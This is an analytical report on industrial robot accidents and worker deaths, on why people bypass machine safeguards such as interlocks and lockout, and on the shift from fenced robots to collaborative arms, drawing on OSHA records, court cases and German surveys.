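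*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem on a larger scale. It used a broad set of search terms, including "machine" and "laser". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches and found that only 1,076 concerned robots.

Layne nevertheless thinks 41 is probably too low. The search left out terms such as "manipulator", and some descriptions were too brief to confirm that a robot was involved. The true number may well be between the two counts.

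### Injuries that workers survived

Non-fatal injuries are more common than deaths but less well recorded. American employers must report a work injury to OSHA if it leads to hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
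| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Amputated fingers; fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

Pinching and pinning were among the injury mechanisms that employers reported most often for stationary robots, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which draws on an analysis of OSHA data. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. Such detection is difficult. Stationary robots amputate fingers more often than any other body part, and a camera system that reliably recognises a standing person may still miss two fingers reaching round the edge of a fixture.

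Seventy-seven accidents in eight years is about ten a year, whereas forklifts caused 1,190 severe injuries in 2022 and 2023, according to OSHA's *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports*. These reports cover only about half of American workers. They exclude deaths, as well as most accidents in states that run their own safety programmes, such as Michigan. Some employers also fail to report injuries. OSHA warns against treating the data as representative.

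The Ohio claims include many smaller injuries. Workers missed a week or less of work in 85% of the 1,076 claims, and open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. In about 58% of the claims, the worker came into contact with an object or piece of equipment. Another 21% involved overexertion, which could mean straining one's back while lifting robot parts, and 11% were falls, slips and trips. The robot had no power in at least 19% of the claims. Many of the injuries counted as "robot-related" therefore did not involve a moving arm hitting someone.

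Claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and those with eight or more days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and better robots contributed. This is plausible, since Ohio's factories presumably had more robots in 2020 than in 2001. But the study has no count of robots or of hours worked near them. It covers only employers insured by the state, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. Fewer factory jobs or a general fall in claims could explain part of the decline.

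The study also classes 76% of the claims as "collaborative". The reviewers applied that label to tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, which conventional robots also do, so the figure does not show that most of the injuries came from the newer arms designed to work beside people. The claims begin in 2001, years before manufacturers sold such arms in any number. The reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of the claims. Where they could tell, 336 robots had no cage and 150 did.

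Staffing agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them from temporary workers placed in factories. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training.

### Korea, Finland and France

Accident series from other countries also contain many injuries during non-routine work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) has the largest series, with 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. A robot caught or crushed the worker in 52% of them and collided with the worker in 36%. Injuries were most often to the hands and fingers, followed by the head and face.

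*La problématique de l'utilisation des robots industriels en matière de sécurité* (Sghaier and Charpentier, 2012) summarises a series of 67 accidents in Finland compiled by the research centre VTT. Sghaier and Charpentier themselves found 30 accidents from 1990 to 2010 in a French database. Ten of the 30 were fatal, a proportion so high that the database must have missed many minor injuries.

| Country | Accidents | What the worker was doing, or how the accident arose |
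| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 | 43% maintenance; 46% "in operation", but on abnormal jobs; 11% installation or preparation |
| Finland | 67 | 55% setting, programming, troubleshooting or maintenance; 13% production |
| France, 1990–2010 | 30, including 10 deaths | Unauthorised access the most common cause |

The Korean category "in operation" has the same ambiguity as the Japanese ministry's figures from the 1980s. Lee and colleagues explain that these accidents happened during abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products were in order, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. If that is true of nearly all of them, hardly any of the 369 accidents happened during undisturbed production. But the researchers don't give a number for each job, so the share is uncertain.

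Sources agree less about causes. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to entering or reaching into a dangerous place. They blame such behaviour on haste, heavy workloads, fatigue and similar pressures. It is just as reasonable to ask why the worker could reach the dangerous place while the robot had power. The French figures have the same problem, since "unauthorised access" includes cases where the cell's layout let people walk in without using the protected entrance. *Safety issues related to industrial robots collaborating with humans*, which draws on Finnish accidents, concludes that it is hard to find simple causes common to those accidents.

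Lee and colleagues also examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers. Together, the assessments listed 70 hazards, most of them mechanical, but left out psychological factors and job stress. Lee and colleagues consider this kind of pressure a common root cause. A late delivery, for example, can tempt a worker to reach into a running cell. An assessor walking round the plant would find that temptation much harder to see than an unguarded pinch point.

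Many of the worst injuries happen because the person is trapped. Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues (2010), in *Safety of interactive robotics*, identified 25 severe robot accidents in Finland, most of which involved crushing a person against a rigid object. They suggest that a robot should move away after a collision to release the pressure, which might have saved the die-cast operator in 1984. At the time of their study, however, safety practice generally allowed such a movement only when a person was supervising the robot. The restriction has some merit, because a robot that backs away from one person may trap another.

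### Why people are left with the abnormal jobs

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, offered an explanation for this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Engineers automate a task partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. This leaves the operators they distrust with the parts that were too irregular to specify, which are the hardest.

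They also become less prepared for it. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who has mostly watched a process may not know what state it is in when it fails. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automation may need the most training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

A welding robot makes thousands of identical welds without help, but a person handles problems such as a bent bracket that won't sit in its clamp, a sensor covered in spatter, or a fault that appears only when the motors are hot. Any of these may require someone to go inside the cell's fence.

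Fences explain part of this pattern. They keep people away during normal production, so a fenced robot can hardly injure anyone until somebody goes in. Nearly all accidents would happen during interventions even if workers were very careful, so a high share of accidents during maintenance does not by itself show that maintenance workers are careless or badly trained.

Injury records offer only limited support for Bainbridge's point about fading skills, because few describe the victim's training. Sghaier and Charpentier report that the French accidents they attribute to errors in using the robot often involved inexperienced people. But the die-cast operator had 15 years' experience and had recently taken a training course.

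Her argument suggests that a foundation model able to pick up a bent bracket or work around a dirty sensor would remove some of the most common reasons for entering a cell. The remaining faults would be rarer and stranger, and the people dealing with them would have less practice.

This makes the work safer only if the number of entries falls by a larger factor than the risk of death per entry rises. Suppose workers enter a cell ten times a day, and a better controller cuts this to once a day. If each entry becomes five times as dangerous, the total risk still falls by half. If each entry becomes twenty times as dangerous, the total risk doubles. No accident series measures the risk per entry, so we can't tell from the records which outcome is more likely.

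### How the robot came to move

Accounts of individual deaths explain why the robot moved while someone was within reach, which the totals leave out. In 1994 a worker at an American wheel manufacturer was adjusting a machine for a new wheel size while holding the robot's controls. According to OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, the worker seems to have set the robot off while leaning over the wheel. The robot moved in to remove the wheel and crushed the worker against it.

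In June 2016, Regina Allen Elsea, 20, entered a robot station at a plant in Cusseta, Alabama, to clear a sensor fault that had stopped the line. The robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her, according to OSHA (Claims Journal, 2016). As in the Japanese death of 1978, clearing the fault may have sent the robot the signal it needed to restart, though OSHA's statement doesn't establish this. OSHA cited the company for having no procedures to prevent start-up during maintenance, and cited two staffing agencies as well.

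The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's account of a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker went into a cell with three robots to adjust a faulty sensor, then asked the operator to run the equipment to see whether the adjustment had worked. The robots completed two cycles without a problem. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

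OSHA's account mentions no malfunction, and the robot was probably repeating a movement that the worker had just watched twice. The worker's reason for going in is unknown. Perhaps the sensor was hard to see from outside, or the worker thought the job was finished after two good cycles. The test needed power, so the robots could not be locked out, but the worker could have stayed out of their reach while it ran.

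A foundation model could make this kind of test more dangerous. A technician who has watched two cycles of a fixed program can usually predict the third. But a robot whose controller works out each movement from new camera images may take a different path on the third cycle, so a spot where it was safe to stand during the first two may no longer be safe.

In November 2023, a robot in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea, killed a man in his forties who worked for a robotics company. Korean press reports said he was checking the robot's sensor, and that the robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. Its arm gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor. The reports suggested the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box.

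This description may make the robot sound more sophisticated than it was. A simple palletizing robot needs only a signal that something has arrived at the pick-up point, and a man leaning over the conveyor can trigger it just as a box can. Such a robot can't misidentify a man because it doesn't identify objects at all. A controller with a foundation model could probably distinguish a person from a box in most images. But the technician's life would then depend on the model recognizing him while he was bent over, half hidden by the conveyor and possibly blocking the camera he had come to inspect. Lockout would have protected him whether or not the robot could recognize him.

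Two more recent deaths happened because someone outside the cell did not know a person was still inside. In one, on 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old was cleaning a sensor in a robot enclosure in the United States. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that sensors at the entrance had stopped the robot as he went in, but a co-worker then reset the machine from the control panel.

On 21 September 2026 a palletizing robot crushed a man in his forties at an Ottogi SF food plant, again in South Gyeongsang, South Korea. He worked for a contractor and died four days later. According to a company filing summarised in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), he and a colleague had gone in to check a fault. The colleague came out, assumed the man had too, and pressed the reset button.

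*작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (Seol, 2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which the plant had stopped the robot during a loading test, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave. The man was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, when the robot restarted. Labour ministry investigators found that nobody had locked out or tagged the robot, according to *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (Choi, 2026). They also found that he usually drove a forklift. At the end of September, the police and the ministry were still investigating why he had been working on the robot.

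In the 2024 death, the safeguard at the entrance stopped the robot, and the failure came at the restart. The reset button works whether or not anyone has checked the cell, so if two people enter and one leaves, the one outside has to know where the other is before pressing it. Personal locks remove that need because the robot can't be restarted until everyone who entered has removed their own lock.

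These deaths don't show how often people restart robots with someone inside, since nobody records the times when the person gets out unhurt. In the Korean series, Lee and colleagues attribute only 13 of the 369 accidents to another person operating the machine. A camera system that detects people could provide an extra check before a restart, and foundation models may make such systems better. This check would be useful as long as the plant kept using locks.

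### Deaths per robot-year

Calculating a death rate requires the number of robots in service each year, which has to be estimated for the United States. OSHA cites figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, showing more than 2 million robots in workplaces worldwide at the end of 2018 and more than 40,000 installed in the United States that year. Layne puts worldwide installations at about 400,000 in 2017. American plants were therefore installing roughly a tenth of the world's new robots. If they also had a tenth of the robots in service, they had about 200,000 in 2018.

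The starting figure is less certain. Factories worldwide installed about 50,000 robots in 1993. If a tenth went to the United States and a robot lasts about 12 years, American plants had perhaps 60,000 in service. A steady rise from 60,000 to 200,000 gives an average of 130,000 robots, or about 3.4 million robot-years over the 26 years of Layne's study.

By this estimate, the 34 deaths involving stationary robots amount to about one per 100,000 robot-years. At that rate, a plant with 500 robots would average one death every 200 years.

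The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If the true total was between 2 million and 5 million robot-years, the rate was between 0.7 and 1.7 deaths per 100,000 robot-years. Chance also adds uncertainty, because a count of 34 deaths is compatible with an underlying risk that would produce anywhere from 24 to 48 on average. Together, these uncertainties give a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5. Any deaths missing from the count would raise the rate. NIOSH's earlier count of 61, which may include mobile robots, would raise the central estimate to nearly two.

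The death rate probably fell over time. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of robots grew considerably. Under the same assumptions about robot numbers, deaths per robot-year fell by about a third. The true drop may have been larger, because the early records had shorter descriptions and Layne's count probably missed more robot-related deaths in those years. But with so few deaths, chance could explain much of the difference.

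Deaths seem to have continued at a similar rate since then. Excluding the natural death, OSHA's keyword list has eight deaths in a little over five years, or about 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's average. The comparison is rough because OSHA's investigations and the BLS census don't cover exactly the same deaths. But the counts show no sign of a surge, even though CDC reports that the number of industrial robots in American factories grew by 10% in 2022.

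This rate doesn't transfer directly to robots controlled by foundation models, because a robot-year counts a welding robot that runs all night behind a fence the same as one that ten people approach every hour. Deaths per thousand entries into robot cells would be a better basis for comparison, but plants rarely publish how often people enter. Studies of whether robots reduce injuries overall count injuries to all workers in a plant or industry, because a robot may also take over work that used to hurt people.

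### What the injury codes leave out

Many of these uncertainties come from the way officials record accidents. In 2019 NIOSH said it was hard to know how often robot injuries happened because there were no standard codes for them (Claims Journal, 2019). Järvinen and colleagues described much the same difficulty in 1992. Investigators in Washington State have to search for robot cases by keyword, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

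NIOSH's *About OIICS* explains that BLS redesigned its injury classification for 2011, which broke the continuity of the data. Layne had to recode the deaths from 1992 to 2010 by hand to make them comparable with later ones. According to *Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities*, BLS asked for comments on another version in 2020, and by the time of Layne's paper it was considering separate codes for robots.

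Such codes would make robot accidents much easier to count, but they would not show whether the robot was waiting for a signal or in a protective stop, who restarted it, or whether someone had bypassed a safeguard. Sanders and colleagues therefore ask for more structured and detailed accounts. The Ohio claims are only one to three sentences each, and in a third of them the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power.

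With foundation models, investigators would also need to record whether a fixed program or a learned model generated the movement. An arm can look identical either way, and a plant may switch from one to the other with a software update. The fatality census also removes brand names from its descriptions. If the same faulty update killed workers at several plants, a researcher reading those descriptions would have little evidence linking the deaths.

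## Why workers and employers bypass safeguards

Bypassing a safeguard means making it ineffective or going around it. Accident reports use the word for several acts that need different remedies. A worker may disable the interlock on a gate, squeeze through a gap beside the gate, or walk in and close the gate behind them so that the machine can run. In other cases, the employer never fitted the safeguard, so there is nothing to bypass.

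### Four ways past a gate

A common type of interlock has a switch on the gate's frame and a separate metal key, called an actuator, on the gate. Closing the gate pushes the actuator into the switch. If a worker unscrews the actuator and leaves it in the switch, the controller still receives the signal for a closed gate, so opening the gate doesn't stop the machine. Everyone on the next shift can then also open the gate while the machine runs, including people who don't know the interlock has been bypassed.

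On 25 June 2020, a worker at a dairy was trying either to clear a jam or to reposition a gate or sensor in a machine that stacks cases on pallets. According to OSHA's account, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*, he went in through a gap between the machine's frame and its interlocked gate. He had not opened the gate, so the machine kept running. A panel moved back to its starting position and crushed him against the frame.

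In February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser went into the machine and closed the interlocked door, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. OSHA's brief account gives no reason for closing the door. Perhaps the fault appeared only while the machine was running, and the machine would run only with the door closed.

| What happens | What the interlock does | Who is in danger | What would help |
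| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone disables the interlock | Signals a closed gate when the gate is open | Everyone who uses the machine until someone repairs it | A safe way to do the task; a switch that is harder to fool |
| Someone enters through a gap | Works, but nobody has opened the gate | The person inside | Closing the gap; sensors that cover the space behind it |
| Someone enters and closes the gate | Works, and allows the machine to start | The person inside | A personal lock that keeps the gate from closing |
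| The employer never fits the safeguard | There is none | Everyone who comes near | Fitting it |

### Wanda Holbrook, 2015

Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. The robots on her line worked in six enclosed zones. The walls between the zones stayed partly lowered during production so that the robots could pass parts across. According to *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021), workers who needed to enter a zone were supposed to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light while the robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose. They were then supposed to open the door and put a lock on it so that it could not close. The other zones kept working.

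On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall to fetch a welded hitch from zone 140. The hitch was out of line, and the robot stopped while stretched across the wall. Holbrook went into zone 150 and found the problem, but she had to stand in zone 140 to guide the robot free with its teach pendant. The procedure required her to go back out through the door, walk to the door of zone 140 and press the button there. She climbed over the wall instead. Because she had not pressed the button, zone 140 still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down.

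After she moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered the fixture as empty, although it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. A robot from zone 130 then brought in the next part and crushed her head. As in the Japanese death of 1978, clearing the fault seems to have produced the signal that started the robot.

State inspectors concluded that a lockout device could have halted the machine and proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. Her employer stopped paying compensation to her husband in April 2016, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment. It later settled for $125,000, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion.

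Her husband also sued Prodomax, which had built the line. Prodomax argued that it was not liable because she had misused its product. Judge Hala Jarbou ruled in 2021 that Prodomax had foreseen this misuse, since its own engineering manager testified that the lowered walls were there to keep people from crossing. The wall stood only 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform directly in front of it. Prodomax objected that nobody can design a machine that stops a determined user from misusing it. Jarbou said this might be true but belonged to a different defence, and she did not decide whether the design was defective.

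Within hours of Holbrook's death, the line had a new program that stopped all the zones around a door when it was opened. This would very probably have saved her, because she had entered zone 150 through its door. But each entry now also stops more of the line, which gives a worker who wants to keep it running a stronger reason to get in without using a door.

### Regina Elsea, 2016

Elsea, who died after entering a robot station to clear a sensor fault, had worked for about three months at Ajin USA, an Alabama supplier of parts to Hyundai and Kia. *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom* (Waldman, 2017) describes the events that led to her death. Bolts often got stuck in the robot next to her workstation, and her team seldom made more than 350 dashboard frames a shift against a quota of 420. When the robot stopped the line on 18 June 2016, the team called maintenance, but nobody came, and Elsea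 and three co-workers eventually went in themselves.

None of the people in the cell had locked out the machinery. This was common at the plant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before the robot struck Elsea, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did nothing. Supervisors had done so twice themselves. Ajin did have written lockout procedures, but it had known for at least two years that supervisors were not effectively enforcing them.

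OSHA also cited Ajin for failing to provide safety locks and for poor machine guarding, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). Even a well-trained worker can't follow a lockout procedure without a lock. David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, partly blamed Hyundai and Kia. He said their production targets were so high that their suppliers' employees often had to work six or seven days a week.

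OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million for Ajin. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to a willful violation of the lockout rule. The court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. A judge upheld most of OSHA's citations in February 2023. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) puts the resulting penalties at more than $1.3 million, while Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023) reports about $1.07 million.

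The sentence also put Ajin on probation for three years, with weekly inspections, an outside auditor and a way for employees to report safety concerns anonymously. These measures make it harder for supervisors to ignore unsafe practices, but none of the measures the Department of Justice lists would stop the bolts from sticking or bring a maintenance technician to the line sooner.

### How common bypassing is

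Safety experts in Germany have twice estimated how often people bypass safeguards. The first study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), came from the HVBG, then the federation of the country's statutory accident insurers. It covered metalworking machines of all kinds, such as presses and lathes, and combined a short questionnaire with a closer look at individual machines.

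*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on a questionnaire sent to people at training centres and to inspectors. About two-thirds of the 940 respondents were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that 14% of protective devices were permanently bypassed and 23% were temporarily bypassed. They also attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to bypassing.

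These figures are informed guesses. Nobody counted the devices, and the insurers' accident statistics had no code for bypassing, so nobody could use them to check the estimated share of accidents. Inspectors may remember the worst machines best, which would make their estimates too high. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower estimate, but still put the share of bypassed devices at almost a third.

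For the second part, inspectors filled out a detailed questionnaire, with the operator if possible, whenever they found a bypassed safeguard on a routine visit. The resulting 202 cases are useful evidence about why people bypass safeguards, but they can't show how common bypassing is, because the inspectors recorded only machines where someone had done it. The inspectors also probably missed changes hidden in software.

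On about 30 to 40% of the machines whose safeguards workers had bypassed for automatic operation or setup, the job could not be done safely without the bypass, according to the full report published by DGUV, the HVBG's successor. When inspectors asked operators what they gained, about a quarter named faster work and higher output. Others wanted to see the process, which the guard hid. Companies tolerated the bypassing in almost 60% of cases, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to do it.

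DGUV's research institute ran another survey between 2020 and 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

| | 2004 questionnaire | 2020–22 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 940, metalworking | 839, all sectors |
| Permanently bypassed | 14% of devices | 10% of machines |
| Temporarily bypassed | 23% of devices | 17% of machines |
| Total | 37% of devices | 27% of machines; 40% in wood and metal companies |

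The total seems to have fallen by more than a quarter, and 57% of the later respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade. But the newer survey covers many more kinds of company, and in wood and metal companies, which most closely match the original sample, the estimate is slightly higher than in 2004. The two surveys also asked about different things, because a machine with five guards counts as bypassed if someone has disabled one of them. The newer sample is also less systematic, since anyone who saw the survey at a trade fair or on social media could answer it. The figures therefore don't establish an overall decline or a rise in metalworking.

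Both surveys link bypassing to the same kinds of work. In the newer one, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards, ahead of setting up (52%) and repair (51%). Much the same jobs appear in the records of robot deaths. But neither survey covers robots separately, so the share of robot cells with a disabled interlock could be well above or below the surveys' estimates.

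### What twelve jams cost

Suppose a robot cell jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift. Locking it out, clearing the jam and restarting takes six minutes, while reaching in without lockout takes 30 seconds. Over the shift, lockout takes 72 minutes and the shortcut takes six, so a worker who always locks out loses 66 more minutes of production, or about 14% of the shift.

I chose these numbers for illustration, but the same sum shows what makes the shortcut more or less tempting.

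| Situation | Stops per shift | Minutes per safe entry | Production lost by working safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 12 | 6 | 66 minutes |
| Six false stops on top of the jams | 18 | 6 | 99 minutes |
| Better parts or grippers halve the jams | 6 | 6 | 33 minutes |
| A redesigned entry procedure takes two minutes | 12 | 2 | 18 minutes |

A false stop occurs when a machine halts although nothing is wrong, for example because dust has covered a sensor. If someone still has to go in and check, it disrupts work as much as a real jam. Workers also learn from false stops that a halt usually means nothing, which may make them less careful when something is wrong. A foundation model that prevents most jams could still cause false stops, for example if it misclassifies a hanging coat as a person and halts the robot.

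A quota determines how much the lost time matters to the people on the line. On an eight-hour shift, Elsea's team would have needed to finish one frame every 69 seconds to meet its quota, so losing 66 minutes would have meant about 58 fewer frames. The team was already missing its quota by about 70 frames on a typical shift. A team that usually finishes an hour early could lock out at every jam and miss its quota by only a few frames.

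Disabling the interlock can be even more tempting, because the worker has to do it only once. In the German cases, this took about 12 minutes on average. If it then saved five and a half minutes at every jam, the total time saved would exceed the time spent by the third jam. Workers who had bypassed a safeguard for one task left it bypassed for automatic operation in 69% of cases, although most could have restored it quickly.

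Entering without lockout also carries a small chance of a terrible accident. If each entry carried a one-in-a-million risk of death, a worker who went in 12 times a shift for 230 shifts a year would make 2,760 entries and face an annual risk of about one in 360. That is a very high risk for a job, yet more than nine in ten such workers would survive 30 years of it and would conclude from experience that the shortcut was safe.

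The German study found signs of this. On a scale from one to six, inspectors rated the danger from the bypassed safeguards at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. DGUV's report attributes the gap partly to experience, since someone who has done something a thousand times without harm comes to believe that no accident will happen. It assumes the inspectors' rating is roughly correct, which is reasonable but not proven.

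An employer can notice the risk more easily than a worker can, because a company with 50 such workers should expect a death about every seven years. The employer also controls most of the factors in the calculation, since it sets the quota, chooses the machine and decides how many maintenance technicians to hire, while a worker controls only whether to take the shortcut.

### Assessing the incentive in advance

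Designers once dealt with bypassing mainly by making it difficult. The older European standard, EN 1088, required interlocks that people could not easily defeat by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a coin or a key. A draft amendment in 2005 added spare actuators and ordinary tools to the list.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks that replaced EN 1088 in 2013, also requires designers to consider why anyone would want to defeat the interlock. It includes a table for this, and DGUV offers a similar assessment matrix. The designer lists every task people do at the machine, from normal production to cleaning and fault-finding, and works through them roughly as follows.

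1. Which operating modes are meant for this task?
2. Can a person do the task in one of those modes with all the safeguards working? If not, people will have to bypass something to do their job, and the design needs to change.
3. If the task is possible, what would a person gain by bypassing the safeguard? The gain might be speed, a better view, less walking or fewer interruptions.
4. Can a change to the machine remove that gain, for example a window in the guard or a slow mode for setting up?

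After reducing the incentive to bypass a safeguard, the designer makes bypassing harder wherever some incentive remains. The designer can put the switch where people can't reach or see it and attach it with fasteners they can't undo. If the switch responds only to its own coded actuator, a spare from another gate won't work. The controller can also check whether the signals are plausible. For example, if a cell has jammed 12 times and the switch has never registered the gate opening, someone has probably disabled the switch.

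In the trade magazine article *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, the engineer Tomei (2012) recalls reviewing, on at least two occasions, machines that had become unusable because of their protective devices.

The method depends on the designer thinking of the right tasks. At Holbrook's plant, listing the task "free a robot that is stuck across the wall" would have shown that the technician starts in one zone and has to finish in another, and that the shortest route is over a low wall. Someone who listed only "enter zone 140" would have found nothing wrong. The standard also deals with interlocks on guards, so filling in the table might not have drawn attention to the gap beside the dairy's gate.

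A robot controlled by a foundation model makes such a list harder to complete. Users can give it a new task by typing an instruction months after the designer has finished the assessment, and the new task will bring its own jams and awkward positions. Someone at the plant would need to repeat the assessment whenever the work changed, and small companies may have nobody to do it. In the newer German survey, an estimated 37% of machines at small companies already had bypassed safeguards, compared with 23% at large ones.

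### Misconduct or poor design?

Employers often explain bypassing as misconduct, in which a worker chooses to ignore a safe method the company provided. If that is the main cause, a few careless people should account for most of the bypassing, and training and discipline should reduce it. Workers may instead bypass safeguards because the machine and the way managers run the plant make the safe method slow or impossible. In that case, bypassing should cluster around particular machines and tasks, persist after training, and fall when someone redesigns the work.

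Some evidence supports the misconduct explanation. In the German cases, about 29% of operators considered themselves brave and were happy to accept the higher risk, and almost a third saw the safeguard as harassment. For most of the machines, there was apparently a safe way to do the job, but people bypassed the safeguard anyway. Holbrook was an experienced technician with a procedure to follow, and her walk to the other door would probably have been short.

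I think the other explanation better accounts for the general pattern. Carelessness alone would not explain why bypassing is so common during fault clearance, or why it depends so much on the type of safeguard. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked gates, but only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which people find less of a hindrance. At Ajin, supervisors broke the rule themselves, so a temporary worker in her third month probably did not see it as binding.

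The newer survey also links bypassing to management. At companies where a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard, respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% at other companies. Bypassing had led to accidents at 37% of these companies and 18% of the others. DGUV takes this as evidence of how strongly managers influence safety. Accidents may also explain part of the link, because a superior can learn about a bypassed safeguard from an accident.

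American law reflects both explanations. An employer can defend itself against a citation by blaming employee misconduct, but only if it enforced its safety rules effectively, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. OSHA must show that the employer knew of the hazard or could have known with reasonable diligence. A supervisor's knowledge can count as the employer's, according to the appeals court in *Sofidel America v. OSHRC*. These rules give companies a reason to enforce lockout, but also a reason to collect signed training forms for their defense.

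Training can correct a mistaken belief, and the gap between the operators' and inspectors' ratings suggests that many operators have one. It could also help the 5% of operators in the German cases who did not know their machine's safeguards had been bypassed. But a worker who is convinced of the danger after training still faces the same 12 jams and the same quota. The die-cast operator who died in 1984 had finished his course three weeks earlier. Discipline may work better than training because it adds a penalty for taking the shortcut, but if the quota stays the same, it may mainly teach workers to take the shortcut when nobody is watching.

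Neither German study tested a remedy, for instance by redesigning some machines, retraining the operators of others and comparing the results. In the newer survey, 72% of respondents favoured "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, and 67% favoured a clear commitment from management. A plant could learn more from its own records if it logged every entry and every lockout, because it could then see whether a few workers were skipping lockouts at many machines or almost everyone was skipping them at one machine. Retraining would make sense in the first case, while in the second the plant should find out why the machine keeps stopping.

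## From cages to shared workspaces, 1996 to 2025

The engineers who first left out the fence did so to let robots help with jobs that still needed people, not to stop workers from bypassing it.

### Why makers removed the fence

In the 1990s, car makers used robots in their body and paint shops, but people still did most of the final assembly. Assembly depends on touch and sight, and robots could not yet do it reliably enough for the factory floor, according to an article in a newsletter from the engineering society SPIE (1997). A fence around an assembly robot would have shut out the people the task required. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, two engineering professors at Northwestern University, worked with General Motors on a machine they called a cobot, which could share a space with its operator.

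The first cobots had no power source of their own, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Twenty Years Later Cobots Co-opt Assembly Lines* (2016). A worker pushed the load, and the cobot kept it on a path that a computer controlled. Later versions added only a little force. Colgate recalled that the inventors had considered powerful motors "but decided it was too dangerous".

The light arms of the late 2000s, by contrast, had motors in every joint and could repeat a task all day without anyone pushing them. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold its first arm in 2008, and the German manufacturer KUKA developed a light arm with the German Aerospace Center. These arms have light links and rounded edges, and they can stop when they detect a collision from the forces or motor currents in their joints.

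The main attraction of robot arms that could work without a fence was commercial. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that these arms take little time to set up, which makes automation worthwhile for small batches and affordable for smaller companies. Doing without a fence also saves floor space, and nobody has to move the fence whenever the robot moves. But smaller companies are less likely to employ anyone who can judge whether a robot is safe without a fence.

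### Four ways to share a space

A collaborative application is a robot task designed so that people may share the space while the robot moves. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that sets out four methods for protecting these people. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* briefly defines each method, and the table expands on those definitions.

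| Method | How the robot behaves | What the person depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored stop | Halts when someone enters the shared space and stays halted, with its power on, while they are there | Sensors that detect everyone inside |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as a person guides it by hand | The person's own control, and a limit on speed |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows as someone approaches and stops before they can reach it | Sensors that measure distance, and a known stopping time |
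| Power and force limiting | May touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them | Limits on speed and force, and blunt surfaces |

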